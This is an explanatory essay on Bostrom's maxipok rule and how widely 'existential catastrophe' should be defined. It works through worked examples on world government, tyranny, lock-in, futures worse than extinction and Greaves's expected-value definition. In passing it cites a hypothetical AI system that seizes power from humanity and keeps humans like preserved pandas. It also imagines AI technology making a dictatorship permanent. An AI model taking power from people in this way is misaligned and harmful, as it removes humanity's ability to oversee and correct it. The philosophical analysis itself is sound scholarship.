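# Defining existential catastrophe to include permanent curtailment, as a defense of survival-first rules

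## The maxipok rule, the cases against it, and the wider definition of catastrophe

Maxipok, short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome", is a rule of thumb for people who want to do good for humanity as a whole, across all of its future. An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the rule in 2002 and gave it this standard wording in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

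Critics of maxipok have built cases in which a follower of the rule seems bound to sacrifice a great deal of freedom, or the quality of everything that comes afterwards, for a slightly lower risk of human extinction. Defenders reply that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. It also includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved, so a follower of maxipok has no reason to make such a sacrifice.

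### The astronomical-waste argument

Maxipok grew out of the more demanding instruction to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best attainable future is worth 1. An option with a 90 percent chance of a future worth 0.8 and a 10 percent chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.72. An option that guarantees survival in a future worth 0.7 has an expected value of 0.7. Someone who maximizes expected value would therefore choose the first option, while someone who cares only about survival would choose the second.

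Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gave the reason for using a simpler rule about catastrophe instead of the full calculation.

1. The reachable universe could support an enormous number of people. Bostrom counts about ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and supposes that ten billion people could live around each. That makes 10²³ people at any one time, and far more if minds can run on computers.
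2. Every delay in settling those stars therefore has a huge cost. On the cautious estimate, each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives.
3. This looks like a case for haste, but galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could bring settlement forward or push it back by years or decades at most. A catastrophe that prevented settlement altogether would forfeit the whole period.
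4. Even a small change in the risk of catastrophe thus outweighs any realistic change in timing. Bostrom reckons that one percentage point less risk is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (One percent of a billion years is 10 million years.)
5. A utilitarian, who wants the largest expected sum of well-being, can accordingly shorten "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" to "Minimize existential risk!"

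The argument depends on a theory of value, an account of what makes one outcome better than another and by how much. In that theory, well-being must add up across people and count the same whenever it occurs, though Bostrom thinks both conditions can be loosened a good deal. He reaches a weaker conclusion for utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. They too have strong reasons to avoid catastrophe, but they must balance safety against the speed of technological progress, because people alive now have to survive long enough to benefit from it.

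Step four compares risk with delay. A delay of a million years takes away a thousandth of a billion-year future, and the longer the future, the smaller the share. But a permanent loss of quality takes away the same share however long the future lasts. If every year is 5 percent worse than it would have been, the whole future is 5 percent worse. Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living and asks how many there will be, so his five steps don't show that a percentage point of extinction risk outweighs a lasting loss of quality. The counterexamples to maxipok arise from this gap in the argument.

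### Why maxipok is not maximin

Maxipok is the main example of a survival-first rule, one that puts avoiding existential catastrophe ahead of other improvements to the future. It differs from maximin, though the two can sound similar. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper in which he first stated maxipok, Bostrom argues that under maximin "we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow." His reason is that no action reduces the risk of extinction to zero. For example, physicists cannot exclude that a collapse of the vacuum began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and will reach us today. The worst case is therefore the same whatever anyone does, and a follower of maximin can only pick the act that would be most rewarding if the end were near.

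A follower of maxipok looks at probabilities instead, and prefers a 2 percent chance of extinction to a 10 percent chance even though the worst case is the same. Bostrom calls maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that aims for a good enough outcome. It separates futures that are OK from those that are not, but doesn't rank the OK ones. If a future worth 0.6 and a future worth 0.95 are both OK, maxipok gives no reason to prefer the better one.

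### Survival at a price

The counterexamples share one structure. Some measure lowers the risk of extinction and also makes the surviving future permanently less free or less good. Suppose that without the measure extinction has probability *r*, and the surviving future is worth *v*. The measure lowers the risk by *d* and destroys a fraction *c* of the surviving future's value. Expected value then goes

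from (1 − *r*) × *v* to (1 − *r* + *d*) × (1 − *c*) × *v*,

and the measure does more harm than good whenever *c* is larger than *d* / (1 − *r* + *d*). Take a measure that cuts the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent. It is worth having as long as it costs less than about 5.3 percent of the value of the surviving future. At a cost of 20 percent it is a bad bargain, since expected value drops from 0.9*v* to 0.76*v*.

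MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, give the best-developed case of this kind, in which a world government ends a small risk of extinction but locks in a modest loss of value. They argue that people who follow maxipok will pass over chances to improve the future that are unrelated to catastrophe, and will sometimes do damage. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, describes this damage as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

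Some of the strongest protections against extinction are also instruments of control. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom lists surveillance among the technologies that could reduce a broad range of risks, and sees a strong initial case for pursuing those technologies as vigorously as possible. He also argues that states should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that rejects controls on a technology capable of destroying the biosphere. Yet earlier in the same paper, he classes as an existential risk a world government that uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make itself proof against revolt. Surveillance technology could therefore help prevent extinction and also help keep such a government in power.

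Someone who takes "existential catastrophe" to mean only extinction follows the extinction-only rule, which is to maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives, whatever its quality. Under this rule, the loss *c* drops out of the formula and only *d* matters, so any measure that reduces the risk at all is worth taking, however large the loss.

The extinction-only rule can require humanity to submit to total tyranny. Suppose a free future is worth 0.8 and a permanent tyranny 0.01, and that the tyrants, by watching everyone, would lower the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent. Humanity must then accept the tyranny under this rule, even though expected value falls from 0.72 to 0.0091, about an eightieth of what it was. A future can also have negative value. Bostrom imagines a world remade to suit a single egoistic mind with overwhelming power, and notes that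 it could turn out "worse than worthless". A follower of the extinction-only rule would have to prefer even that world to a free one with a slightly higher risk of extinction.

An objection of this strength would finish maxipok if maxipok were the extinction-only rule. Bostrom's definition of catastrophe is what separates them.

### The wider definition

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Potential means, roughly, what humanity or its successors could still achieve. He sorts existential catastrophes into four classes using the concept of technological maturity, the stage at which a civilization is close to the greatest feasible productive power and control over nature.

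| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A pandemic kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilization collapses and never recovers |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | A stable, repressive world regime permits only a sliver of the good that its technology could bring about |
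| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good | A flourishing civilization slowly loses everything that made it worth having |

The dispute over maxipok mostly concerns flawed realization, and the two adverbs in its description. Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody could feasibly correct the flaw afterwards, and "dismally" to mean that the flawed future holds only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have realized. Both conditions must hold, so the category excludes a murderous regime that falls after ten years, as well as a permanent regime whose only fault is minor, such as denying its citizens one public holiday a year.

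A tyranny can also count as permanent stagnation, if its rulers stop technology before it matures. Bostrom drew this distinction in 2002. He used "crunch" for cases such as a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and freezes progress, and "shriek" for cases such as an intolerant government that has very advanced technology but realizes only a very small part of the good it could do. Both regimes count as catastrophes, even if they keep their subjects alive for a million years.

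In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020), another Oxford philosopher, defines existential risks more briefly as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". These include extinction, a worldwide collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a dystopia with no way out. A new dark age would be terrible but would not qualify, because people could emerge from it.

Ord sorts the cases by what humanity gets locked into, without relying on technological maturity. Lock-in means entering a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. That state might be a world without humans, a world without civilization, or, as Ord writes later in the book, a world whose civilization is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

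In a 2019 talk in London, Ord compared extinction to a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime rules everybody and is bent on perpetuating itself. Before the regime takes power, a vast range of futures is open to humanity. Afterwards, only a narrow range of terrible ones remains. Extinction leaves only a single future, with no human flourishing in it, but both outcomes rule out nearly everything that people might have gone on to do. The comparison concerns which futures are still possible, so it does not depend on how many people die.

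### Why extinction alone seemed too narrow

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) starts from the simplest definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Its Example A illustrates the point about timing. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and leaves no chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming is impossible for decades, and the last humans die.

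On the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe in this story. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that the eruption was bad, but they think most of the damage came thousands of years earlier, when the regime became impossible to remove. After that, something was eventually going to wipe humanity out. If, for illustration, humanity's prospects were worth 0.8 before the takeover and 0.01 after it, the takeover destroyed 0.79 and the eruption destroyed 0.01. Bostrom's definition counts the takeover as the catastrophe because nearly all of the loss happened then.

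The choice of definition affects what people would do. Given warning of the whole sequence, someone using the simple definition would count it a complete success to store enough food for the tyranny to survive the ash, while someone using the wider definition would try to stop the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still see merit in the simple definition because it is crisp and easy to understand, and they recommend the phrase "extinction risk" when a writer means extinction.

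Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries to define extinction more carefully. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition should cover only premature extinction. It also shouldn't depend on the survival of our biological species, since our descendants might evolve into something else and carry on perfectly well. Greaves arrives at the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, but finds that this definition still leaves out much of what worries people who study these risks. It omits a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with no advanced civilization ever again; permanent rule by an oppressive world regime; and climate change so severe that the Earth can support far fewer people at any time, even if the date of extinction stays the same.

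Greaves adds that some people doubt that early extinction would be a great loss, for example because they give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness. Many of them would still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a disaster on the largest scale, and they need a word for it. This seems right, so the case for a wider concept does not depend on the astronomical-waste argument or on wanting to defend maxipok.

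### What Bostrom made the definition for

Bostrom's definition of existential risk already included permanent curtailment when he first stated maxipok, so he can't be suspected of widening it later to escape a counterexample. His 2002 paper defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and near the end it stated maxipok in terms of that definition. MacAskill and Assadi published their case against the rule 24 years later.

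Bostrom wanted the definition for classifying risks, which he sorted by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

Bostrom's idea of a "terminal" outcome included loss of freedom as well as death from the start. His examples for an individual are death, permanent severe brain damage and a lifetime in prison. For a group, he mentions permanent enslavement alongside annihilation. An inescapable world tyranny would be terminal for humanity in the same way that a lifetime in prison is for one person. The harm also had to be permanent. Bostrom judges that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

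He singled out this part of the grid because the usual ways of managing risk fail there. People learned to cope with fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but nobody can learn that way from an existential catastrophe. Institutions and habits developed for smaller dangers may not help. Markets may underprovide protection because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. These problems apply to an unbreakable tyranny as much as to an asteroid, which is a good reason to put them in one category.

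The wider category of existential catastrophe is less clearly suited to a decision rule than to identifying dangers that need special foresight. A government doing the latter can tolerate a blurred boundary because the central cases are clear. Extinction and permanent global slavery count as existential catastrophes, while a recession does not. The boundary matters much more to a person who sets out to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Two futures of nearly equal value may fall on opposite sides of it, and that person will treat one as success and the other as total failure.

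### The reply to the counterexamples

The defense of maxipok is that a future permanently and drastically worse than it could have been is itself an existential catastrophe. A measure that secures survival by bringing about such a future therefore does not raise the probability of an OK outcome, so maxipok does not support it.

The reply succeeds completely in the case of the watchful tyrants. Humanity has a 90 percent chance of an OK outcome without the tyrants and no chance with them, because the only possible results under them, extinction and permanent tyranny, are both catastrophes. A follower of maxipok must therefore refuse the bargain, while a follower of the extinction-only rule must accept it.

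The wider definition also helps when tyranny is only a risk. Suppose a surveillance program would cut the probability of extinction from 10 percent to 2 percent but raise the probability of permanent tyranny from zero to 5 percent. The total probability of catastrophe would fall from 10 percent to 7 percent, so maxipok would favor the program. If the program instead raised the probability of tyranny to 9 percent, the total would rise to 11 percent, and maxipok would count against the program. The extinction-only rule would favor it in both cases. People who use the wider definition can weigh safety against liberty within the rule by adding the two probabilities.

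These cases are easy because the tyranny is nearly worthless and lasts forever. It is unclear whether the reply also works when survival requires a smaller sacrifice, when the damage might someday be undone, or when people disagree about whether it is damage. It is also unclear whether maxipok still offers any guidance of its own. Its defenders have to judge how good a surviving future would be before they can say whether it is a catastrophe. Someone who has made that judgment for every option, and knows the probabilities, could just choose the option with the highest expected value.

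## How large a loss has to be before it counts

On Bostrom's definition, a permanent loss is an existential catastrophe only if it is also drastic, but he doesn't specify how large a drastic loss is. Testing the defense of maxipok requires a threshold, the share of attainable value below which a future counts as an existential catastrophe. If the threshold is 0.5, a future worth 0.6 is OK and one worth 0.4 is a catastrophe. To keep the arithmetic short, this section assumes that people who survive without sacrifice reach the best attainable future, worth 1.

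### A future worth 5 percent

Suppose humanity faces a 10 percent risk of extinction. A new world regime could eliminate that risk, but it would be permanent and would limit the future to 5 percent of its attainable value. Expected value is 0.9 without the regime and 0.05 with it.

As in the case of the watchful tyrants, followers of the extinction-only rule must welcome the regime while followers of maxipok must reject it, so the wider definition defeats this counterexample. A future worth 0.05 is a catastrophe on any sensible reading of "drastic". Greaves, for example, would let "a large fraction" of value mean either 90 percent or 50 percent, which puts the threshold at 0.1 or 0.5. The regime's future falls below both, and it also fits Ord's description of a dystopia with little or no value.

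Critics of maxipok don't dispute that people can survive an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi give their own examples, including an AI system that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but preserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have preserved giant pandas.

Turning the regime down is sometimes a mistake, though. If extinction were 97 percent likely without the regime, expected value would be 0.03 without it and 0.05 with it. A follower of maxipok would still refuse, because a 3 percent chance of an OK outcome beats no chance. But treating the regime's future as worthless does little harm, because the mistake loses only 0.02 in expected value here and could never lose more than 0.05, the full value of that future.

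### Strong World Government

MacAskill and Assadi's own counterexample, Strong World Government, involves a much smaller loss. In this scenario, small terrorist groups can kill everyone on Earth with advanced bioweapons, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to 0. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control over citizens, which would make civilization 5 percent less valuable at every future time.

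Without the world government, humanity has a 99 percent chance of a future worth 1, so the expected value is 0.99. With it, humanity is certain of a future worth 0.95, so the government is the worse option by 0.04. Yet a loss of 5 percent isn't drastic in any ordinary sense, and a future worth 0.95 is well above a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. The government therefore raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99 percent to 100 percent, and followers of maxipok must vote for it. Followers of the extinction-only rule would vote the same way, so the wider definition makes no difference here.

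A formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* makes it easy to see what maxipok leaves out. It splits the effect of any action into two parts:

existential impact = (*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b*

trajectory impact = *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*)

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the average value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript *x* marks the action, and *b* marks a baseline in which the decision-maker wastes the time or money available. For the world government, existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or 0.01, and trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The total is −0.04. A follower of maxipok considers only whether *P* goes up, and so ignores the loss of 0.05.

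"Drastic" has to mean a large share of the future, not just a large number of lives. A defender might answer that losing 5 percent is drastic enough, because if 10²³ people could be alive at one time, as Bostrom estimates, it means losing room for 5 × 10²¹ people forever. But by that standard even a one-second delay in settling the stars would be an existential catastrophe, since it forgoes trillions of possible lives, and the definition would be too broad to be useful.

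Asking what form the loss takes is more promising. Suppose the world government had a 5 percent chance of becoming a permanent, worthless tyranny and a 95 percent chance of doing no lasting harm. Its expected value would again be 0.95, but the chance of an OK outcome would drop from 99 percent to 95 percent, and followers of maxipok would correctly vote against the government. They go wrong only when the loss is spread thinly over all the futures in which people survive, as MacAskill and Assadi stipulate. One commenter on Forethought's summary suspects that such losses are uncommon, because most harmful lock-ins would leave a world less than 10 percent as good. That may be so, but MacAskill and Assadi's case is coherent, and maxipok gives the wrong answer in it.

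Small losses can also add up. Suppose humanity faces a series of dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and can remove each one by permanently giving up 5 percent of whatever value remains. With a threshold of 0.5, followers of maxipok will make this trade thirteen times. The future is then worth 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, and they stop only because a fourteenth trade would reduce it to 0.49. They have given up nearly half of everything humanity could achieve, though no single loss looked drastic. If they had refused all thirteen trades, they would have had about an 88 percent chance of a future worth 1.

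### A stricter threshold

The obvious fix is to count smaller losses as catastrophes. If the threshold is 0.96, the world government's future, at 0.95, falls just below it. Forming the government would then cut the probability of an OK outcome from 99 percent to 0, so followers of maxipok would correctly vote against it.

If the risk of extinction rises from 1 percent to 60 percent and everything else stays the same, expected value is 0.4 without the government and 0.95 with it, which strongly favors forming it. But with a threshold of 0.96, the probability of an OK outcome is 40 percent without the government and 0 with it. The stricter rule therefore requires choosing a 60 percent chance of extinction over a certain future worth 0.95. That choice loses 0.55 in expected value, almost fourteen times the loss from the original mistake.

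The table compares the two thresholds. In every row, the measure removes all risk of extinction.

| Extinction risk without the measure | Expected value without the measure | Value of the future with the measure | Choice with higher expected value | Choice with threshold 0.5 | Choice with threshold 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.05 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | Refuse | Accept (wrong) | Refuse |
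| 60% | 0.40 | 0.95 | Accept | Accept | Refuse (wrong) |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.45 | Accept | Refuse (wrong) | Refuse (wrong) |

People who use the lower threshold err in both directions. They give up too much to remove a 1 percent risk, and they refuse a future worth 0.45 when the alternative is probably extinction.

A high threshold has another drawback if even the best future people can realistically hope for falls below it. Suppose that future is worth 0.9 and the threshold is 0.96. Both that future and extinction then count as catastrophes, so the probability of an OK outcome is 0 whatever anyone does. The survival-first rule would therefore give no reason to reduce the risk of extinction from 99 percent to 1 percent.

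The formula for existential and trajectory impact also fails at this threshold. If the world government's future counts as a catastrophe, *Pₓ* is 0 and existential impact is (0 − 0.99) × 1, or −0.99, although the true loss is still 0.04. Trajectory impact disappears because there is no OK future left to average. The formula gives every catastrophe a value of 0, which is close enough for a future worth 0.05 but badly wrong for one worth 0.95. Forethought's summary describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future "roughly as bad as human extinction", and only a low threshold fits that description.

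### Why no fixed threshold works

Both kinds of error follow from simple algebra. Let *r* be the risk of extinction without the measure, *L* the share of the future's value that the measure permanently destroys, and *t* the threshold. As before, the measure removes all of that risk.

1. Refusing the measure has an expected value of 1 − *r*, and accepting it has an expected value of 1 − *L*. Someone who maximizes expected value accepts when *L* is less than *r*.
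2. Under the threshold rule, the future with the measure is OK if 1 − *L* is at least *t*, which is the same as saying that *L* is at most 1 − *t*. The probability of an OK outcome is then 1 with the measure and only 1 − *r* without it, so a follower of the rule accepts.
3. If *L* is greater than 1 − *t*, the probability of an OK outcome is 0 with the measure, and a follower of the rule refuses. The size of *r* makes no difference, as long as extinction isn't certain.
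4. One method therefore compares *L* with *r*, and the other compares *L* with 1 − *t*. They agree for every *L* only if 1 − *t* equals *r*, so the threshold must be 1 − *r*. (When *L* is exactly *r*, the two options tie in expected value and either choice is fine.)

The right threshold is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the risk of extinction, so it is 0.99 when the risk is 1 percent and 0.4 when it is 60 percent. But 1 − *r* is also the expected value of refusing the measure. People who set the threshold correctly and then ask whether the future the measure offers is better are therefore already comparing expected values, and they don't need a threshold.

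The algebra also limits the value that a wrong threshold *t* can lose to the gap between *t* and 1 − *r*. If *t* is below 1 − *r*, the worst mistake is to accept a future worth exactly *t* when refusing would have been worth 1 − *r*. If *t* is above 1 − *r*, the worst mistake is to refuse a future worth almost *t* and settle for 1 − *r*. A threshold of 0.5 can therefore lose up to 0.49 when the risk is 1 percent, and a threshold of 0.96 can lose up to 0.56 when the risk is 60 percent. For someone who knew nothing about the risks ahead, 0.5 would be a reasonable choice because the loss could never exceed 0.5, though that is still half of all attainable value.

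Perhaps a defender could let the threshold vary, setting it high when extinction is unlikely and low when extinction is likely. This helps, but the right threshold also depends on how much of the risk a measure removes. If a measure lowers the risk by only *d*, accepting it has an expected value of (1 − *r* + *d*) × (1 − *L*), and the threshold that matches expected value becomes

*t* = (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *d*).

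Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent, and governments are considering two measures. Either would reduce the value of the future, if humanity survives, from 1 to 0.92. A full measure would remove the whole risk and raise expected value from 0.90 to 0.92, so governments should accept it. A half measure would leave a 5 percent risk and lower expected value to 0.95 × 0.92, or about 0.87, so they should refuse it. The formula gives a threshold of 0.90 for the full measure and about 0.95 for the half measure.

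But the survivors' future is the same in both cases. It would have to count as OK if the full measure brought it about and as an existential catastrophe if the half measure did. "Existential catastrophe" would then mean little more than "the result of a bad bargain", and it could no longer explain why a bargain was bad. A defender who wants the term to describe how the future turns out has to keep the threshold fixed across such choices, and so has to accept some errors. (Making the threshold uncertain or graded would soften the jump from success to failure, but it also brings the rule closer to expected value.)

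### Futures worse than extinction

A rule that sorts futures into only two classes also fails to distinguish between very bad outcomes. Extinction is worth 0, and some futures could be worth less. MacAskill and Assadi describe one, Common-sense Infernotopia, in which every resource in the solar system goes to keeping a vast population alive in extreme pain for a very long time. Both this future and extinction are existential catastrophes on the wider definition, so they count as equally bad under maxipok.

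Suppose a cautious policy carries a 10 percent chance of extinction, and a risky policy carries a 9 percent chance of a permanent future worth −5. If things go well, either policy leads to a future worth 1. Followers of maxipok choose the risky policy, because a 9 percent chance of catastrophe is lower than a 10 percent chance. The expected values are

cautious policy: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

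risky policy: 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × (−5) = 0.46.

They give up nearly half of the expected value to make catastrophe one percentage point less likely. The policies break even when the bad future is worth about −0.11, which is far less terrible than −5. At any lower value, the cautious policy is better and this trade is a mistake.

No threshold fixes this. With any threshold above 0, extinction and the future worth −5 both count as catastrophes. A threshold of −1 would separate them, but then extinction would count as an OK outcome, and followers of the rule would have no reason to prevent it.

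A more natural repair would be to add a third class for futures worse than extinction, but its users would have to decide how the classes compare. If avoiding the third class always came first, they would have to choose certain extinction over a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of a future worth −0.01 and otherwise the best attainable future. If they instead traded one kind of catastrophe against the other, they would need to say how much extinction risk equals a given risk of the worse future, which requires putting values on both.

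The possible loss from these errors is also much larger. As long as every future is worth between 0 and 1, no mistake can lose more than 1. Forethought argues in its summary that badness almost certainly has no lower bound, because one can always add more awful things to a world. The resources within reach would set a practical limit, but it could lie far below −5. If the bad future in the example were worth −50, the risky policy would have an expected value of −3.59, which is worse than certain extinction, but followers of maxipok would still choose it.

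In another of MacAskill and Assadi's cases, the world is heading for Infernotopia, and a decision-maker can either do nothing or use a powerful technology that will either end civilization painlessly before the suffering starts or make the hell ten times as populous. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats it as fairly plausible that a hell with ten times as many people would be ten times as bad. If so, the technology is worth using only when the chance of the larger hell is below 10 percent. (The paper attaches the 10 percent to the chance of painless extinction, which looks like a slip.) Maxipok gives no reason to prefer either option at any odds, because the probability of an OK outcome is 0 whichever is chosen.

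Greaves deliberately puts events about as bad as premature extinction in the same category as events that are worse. This makes sense for picking out dangers that deserve special attention. Greaves measures the damage against the value that humanity would lose by going painlessly extinct at once. On that measure, extinction destroys 100 percent of the future's value, while a fall from 1 to −5 destroys 600 percent. Both figures are far above any reasonable cutoff, so both events belong on a list of dangers, but someone choosing between the cautious and the risky policy also needs to know how large each loss is.

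A commenter on Forethought's summary argues that the far future is unlikely to contain vast numbers of lives worse than death, because people could end such lives themselves. The commenter makes an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten altruists. The argument has some force for societies whose members are free, but the regimes at issue here control their subjects permanently and could also take away their freedom to die.

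A very small probability of such a future can matter. For example, a measure might remove a 10 percent risk of extinction but create a 0.2 percent chance of a future worth −50. This would lower expected value slightly, from 0.900 to 0.898. Under maxipok, it would still look like a great success because it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 90 percent to 99.8 percent.

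## How permanent a loss has to be before it counts

The examples so far assume that the tyrannies last forever. A real regime that looks unbreakable may fall after three centuries, and people deciding today whether to risk such a regime can only estimate the chance that it will end. Bostrom's definition requires a loss to be both drastic and permanent, so anyone using it needs a way to account for a lock-in that might end.

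### A tyranny with a way out

In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems right to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent a takeover with no chance of escape. But if humanity does escape and recover, the loss of potential wasn't permanent.

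Ord later chose to include losses "where there remains some remote chance of recovery", though he leaves the thresholds vague. A post for the research organization Convergence Analysis quotes this passage from *The Precipice*. Greaves discusses a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a global dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is around a 1 percent chance that someone will overthrow it. Greaves also thinks the takeover is an existential catastrophe despite this small chance of recovery.

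Most people would call the takeover an existential catastrophe if the chance of escape were 1 percent, but few would if it were 90 percent. The threshold between them depends on what "potential" means.

### Three meanings of "potential"

The simplest meaning of humanity's "potential" is the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects, first, that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even if humanity died out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back in place, so on this definition extinction would leave humanity's potential intact. Greaves's second objection is that a takeover with a small chance of escape leaves the best possible future as good as before. A defender could count only realistic futures, but would then have to say how probable a future must be to qualify. It is hard to see why a future with a 2 percent chance should count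 in full and one with a 0.5 percent chance not at all.

Potential could instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves objects that many of the futures people fear are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act well. If dictators took over, for example, humanity's best course would include their resignation, and the future could then be excellent. On this definition, the takeover would destroy very little potential.

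Leaving the rulers out of "humanity" would not fully solve this. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that future dictators may be able to design their subjects to support them. Such subjects could rebel but never would. MacAskill similarly thinks lock-in should include societies whose leaders could change course but won't.

The remaining candidate is plain expected value, with no assumption that people will behave well. Greaves concludes that definitions based on potential, properly understood, are equivalent to definitions based on expected value, and would rather drop the word "potential". This is an argument by elimination, so someone might still find a fourth reading. But any good reading has to reflect both how likely escape is and how much it would be worth, and expected value is the standard way to combine them.

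### The expected-value definition

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Greaves turns the idea into a formula. In simplified notation, an event is an existential catastrophe if

*E*(before) − *E*(after) > *α* × (*E*(before) − *E*(extinct)).

*E*(before) is the expected value of the future without assuming that the event happens, *E*(after) is its expected value given the event, and *E*(extinct) is its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. The fraction *α* is the share of the value at stake that must be lost, which is 0.9 or 0.5 on Greaves's two readings of "a large fraction". If extinction is worth 0, the condition is that the event destroys more than a share *α* of expected value.

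Suppose the expected value of humanity's future is 1 until a regime takes over. A future under the regime is worth 0.05, but people have a chance *q* of escaping early enough to recover everything. Expected value after the takeover is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.05, so the takeover lowers expected value by 0.95 × (1 − *q*).

| Chance of escape | Expected value after the takeover | Share lost | Catastrophe if *α* = 0.9? | Catastrophe if *α* = 0.5? |
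|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 0.24 | 76% | No | Yes |
| 50% | 0.525 | 47.5% | No | No |

The takeover is an existential catastrophe if the chance of escape is below about 5 percent when *α* is 0.9, and below about 47 percent when *α* is 0.5. With *α* at 0.5, a regime that humanity had a 40 percent chance of outliving would still belong in the same category as extinction.

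The formula also merges severity and permanence, which Bostrom treated as separate conditions. A permanent regime worth 0.5 destroys half of expected value, and so does a worthless regime with a 50 percent chance of escape. A large enough loss could qualify even if it were temporary. In Greaves's case "Short-lived astronomical suffering," a sadist creates an enormous number of people this century who are tortured all their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, expected value falls as much as it would in an extinction.

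Greaves calls the case unrealistic but suggests excluding it with a permanence condition, and the definition Greaves settles on includes the word "permanent". The condition has to apply to the forecast at the time of the event. A takeover that leaves a small chance of escape lowers expected well-being at every later date, so it meets the condition, and a lucky escape afterwards doesn't change that forecast. If the condition instead required the loss to actually persist at every later date, Example B would be a puzzle again.

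### Secret lock-in

Greaves also has to say what it means for an event to "bring about" a fall in expected value. In the thought experiment Secret lock-in, a dictatorship takes over the world and people organize a resistance, reasonably hoping to win within their lifetimes. Only the dictatorship's inner circle knows that its AI technology has already made the regime impossible to remove. Suppose the public then discovers compelling evidence of this. Most people would say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and the public only learned of it through the discovery.

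Whether the formula gives the same answer depends on how *E*(after) is calculated. Suppose that before the discovery, people's evidence supports a 10 percent probability that the regime is permanent. If it is permanent, the future is worth 0.05. If not, humanity recovers a future worth 1. The expected value is then 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1, or 0.905.

One method is conditioning, the ordinary way of learning from evidence. People discard every possibility in which the evidence doesn't appear and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If the evidence is conclusive, only the possibilities with a permanent regime remain, and expected value drops to 0.05. Under this method, the discovery itself counts as destroying 94 percent of expected value, which makes it an existential catastrophe even when *α* is 0.9.

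The other method, counterfactual imaging, evaluates an event by what it would cause. Here, that means working out what would happen if the evidence appeared and everything before it stayed the same. Evidence that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the probability that it can be overthrown stays at 90 percent, and in those cases the evidence is misleading. Expected value remains 0.905, so the discovery isn't a catastrophe.

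Greaves mildly prefers imaging for this reason. Counting the discovery as a catastrophe might do little practical harm, because people can hardly make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. Under imaging, whether an event counts as a catastrophe still depends on how we describe it. With the numbers above, "a dictatorship takes over" doesn't count, because it lowers expected value only from 1 to 0.905, but "a dictatorship takes over and cannot be removed" does, because it lowers expected value to 0.05.

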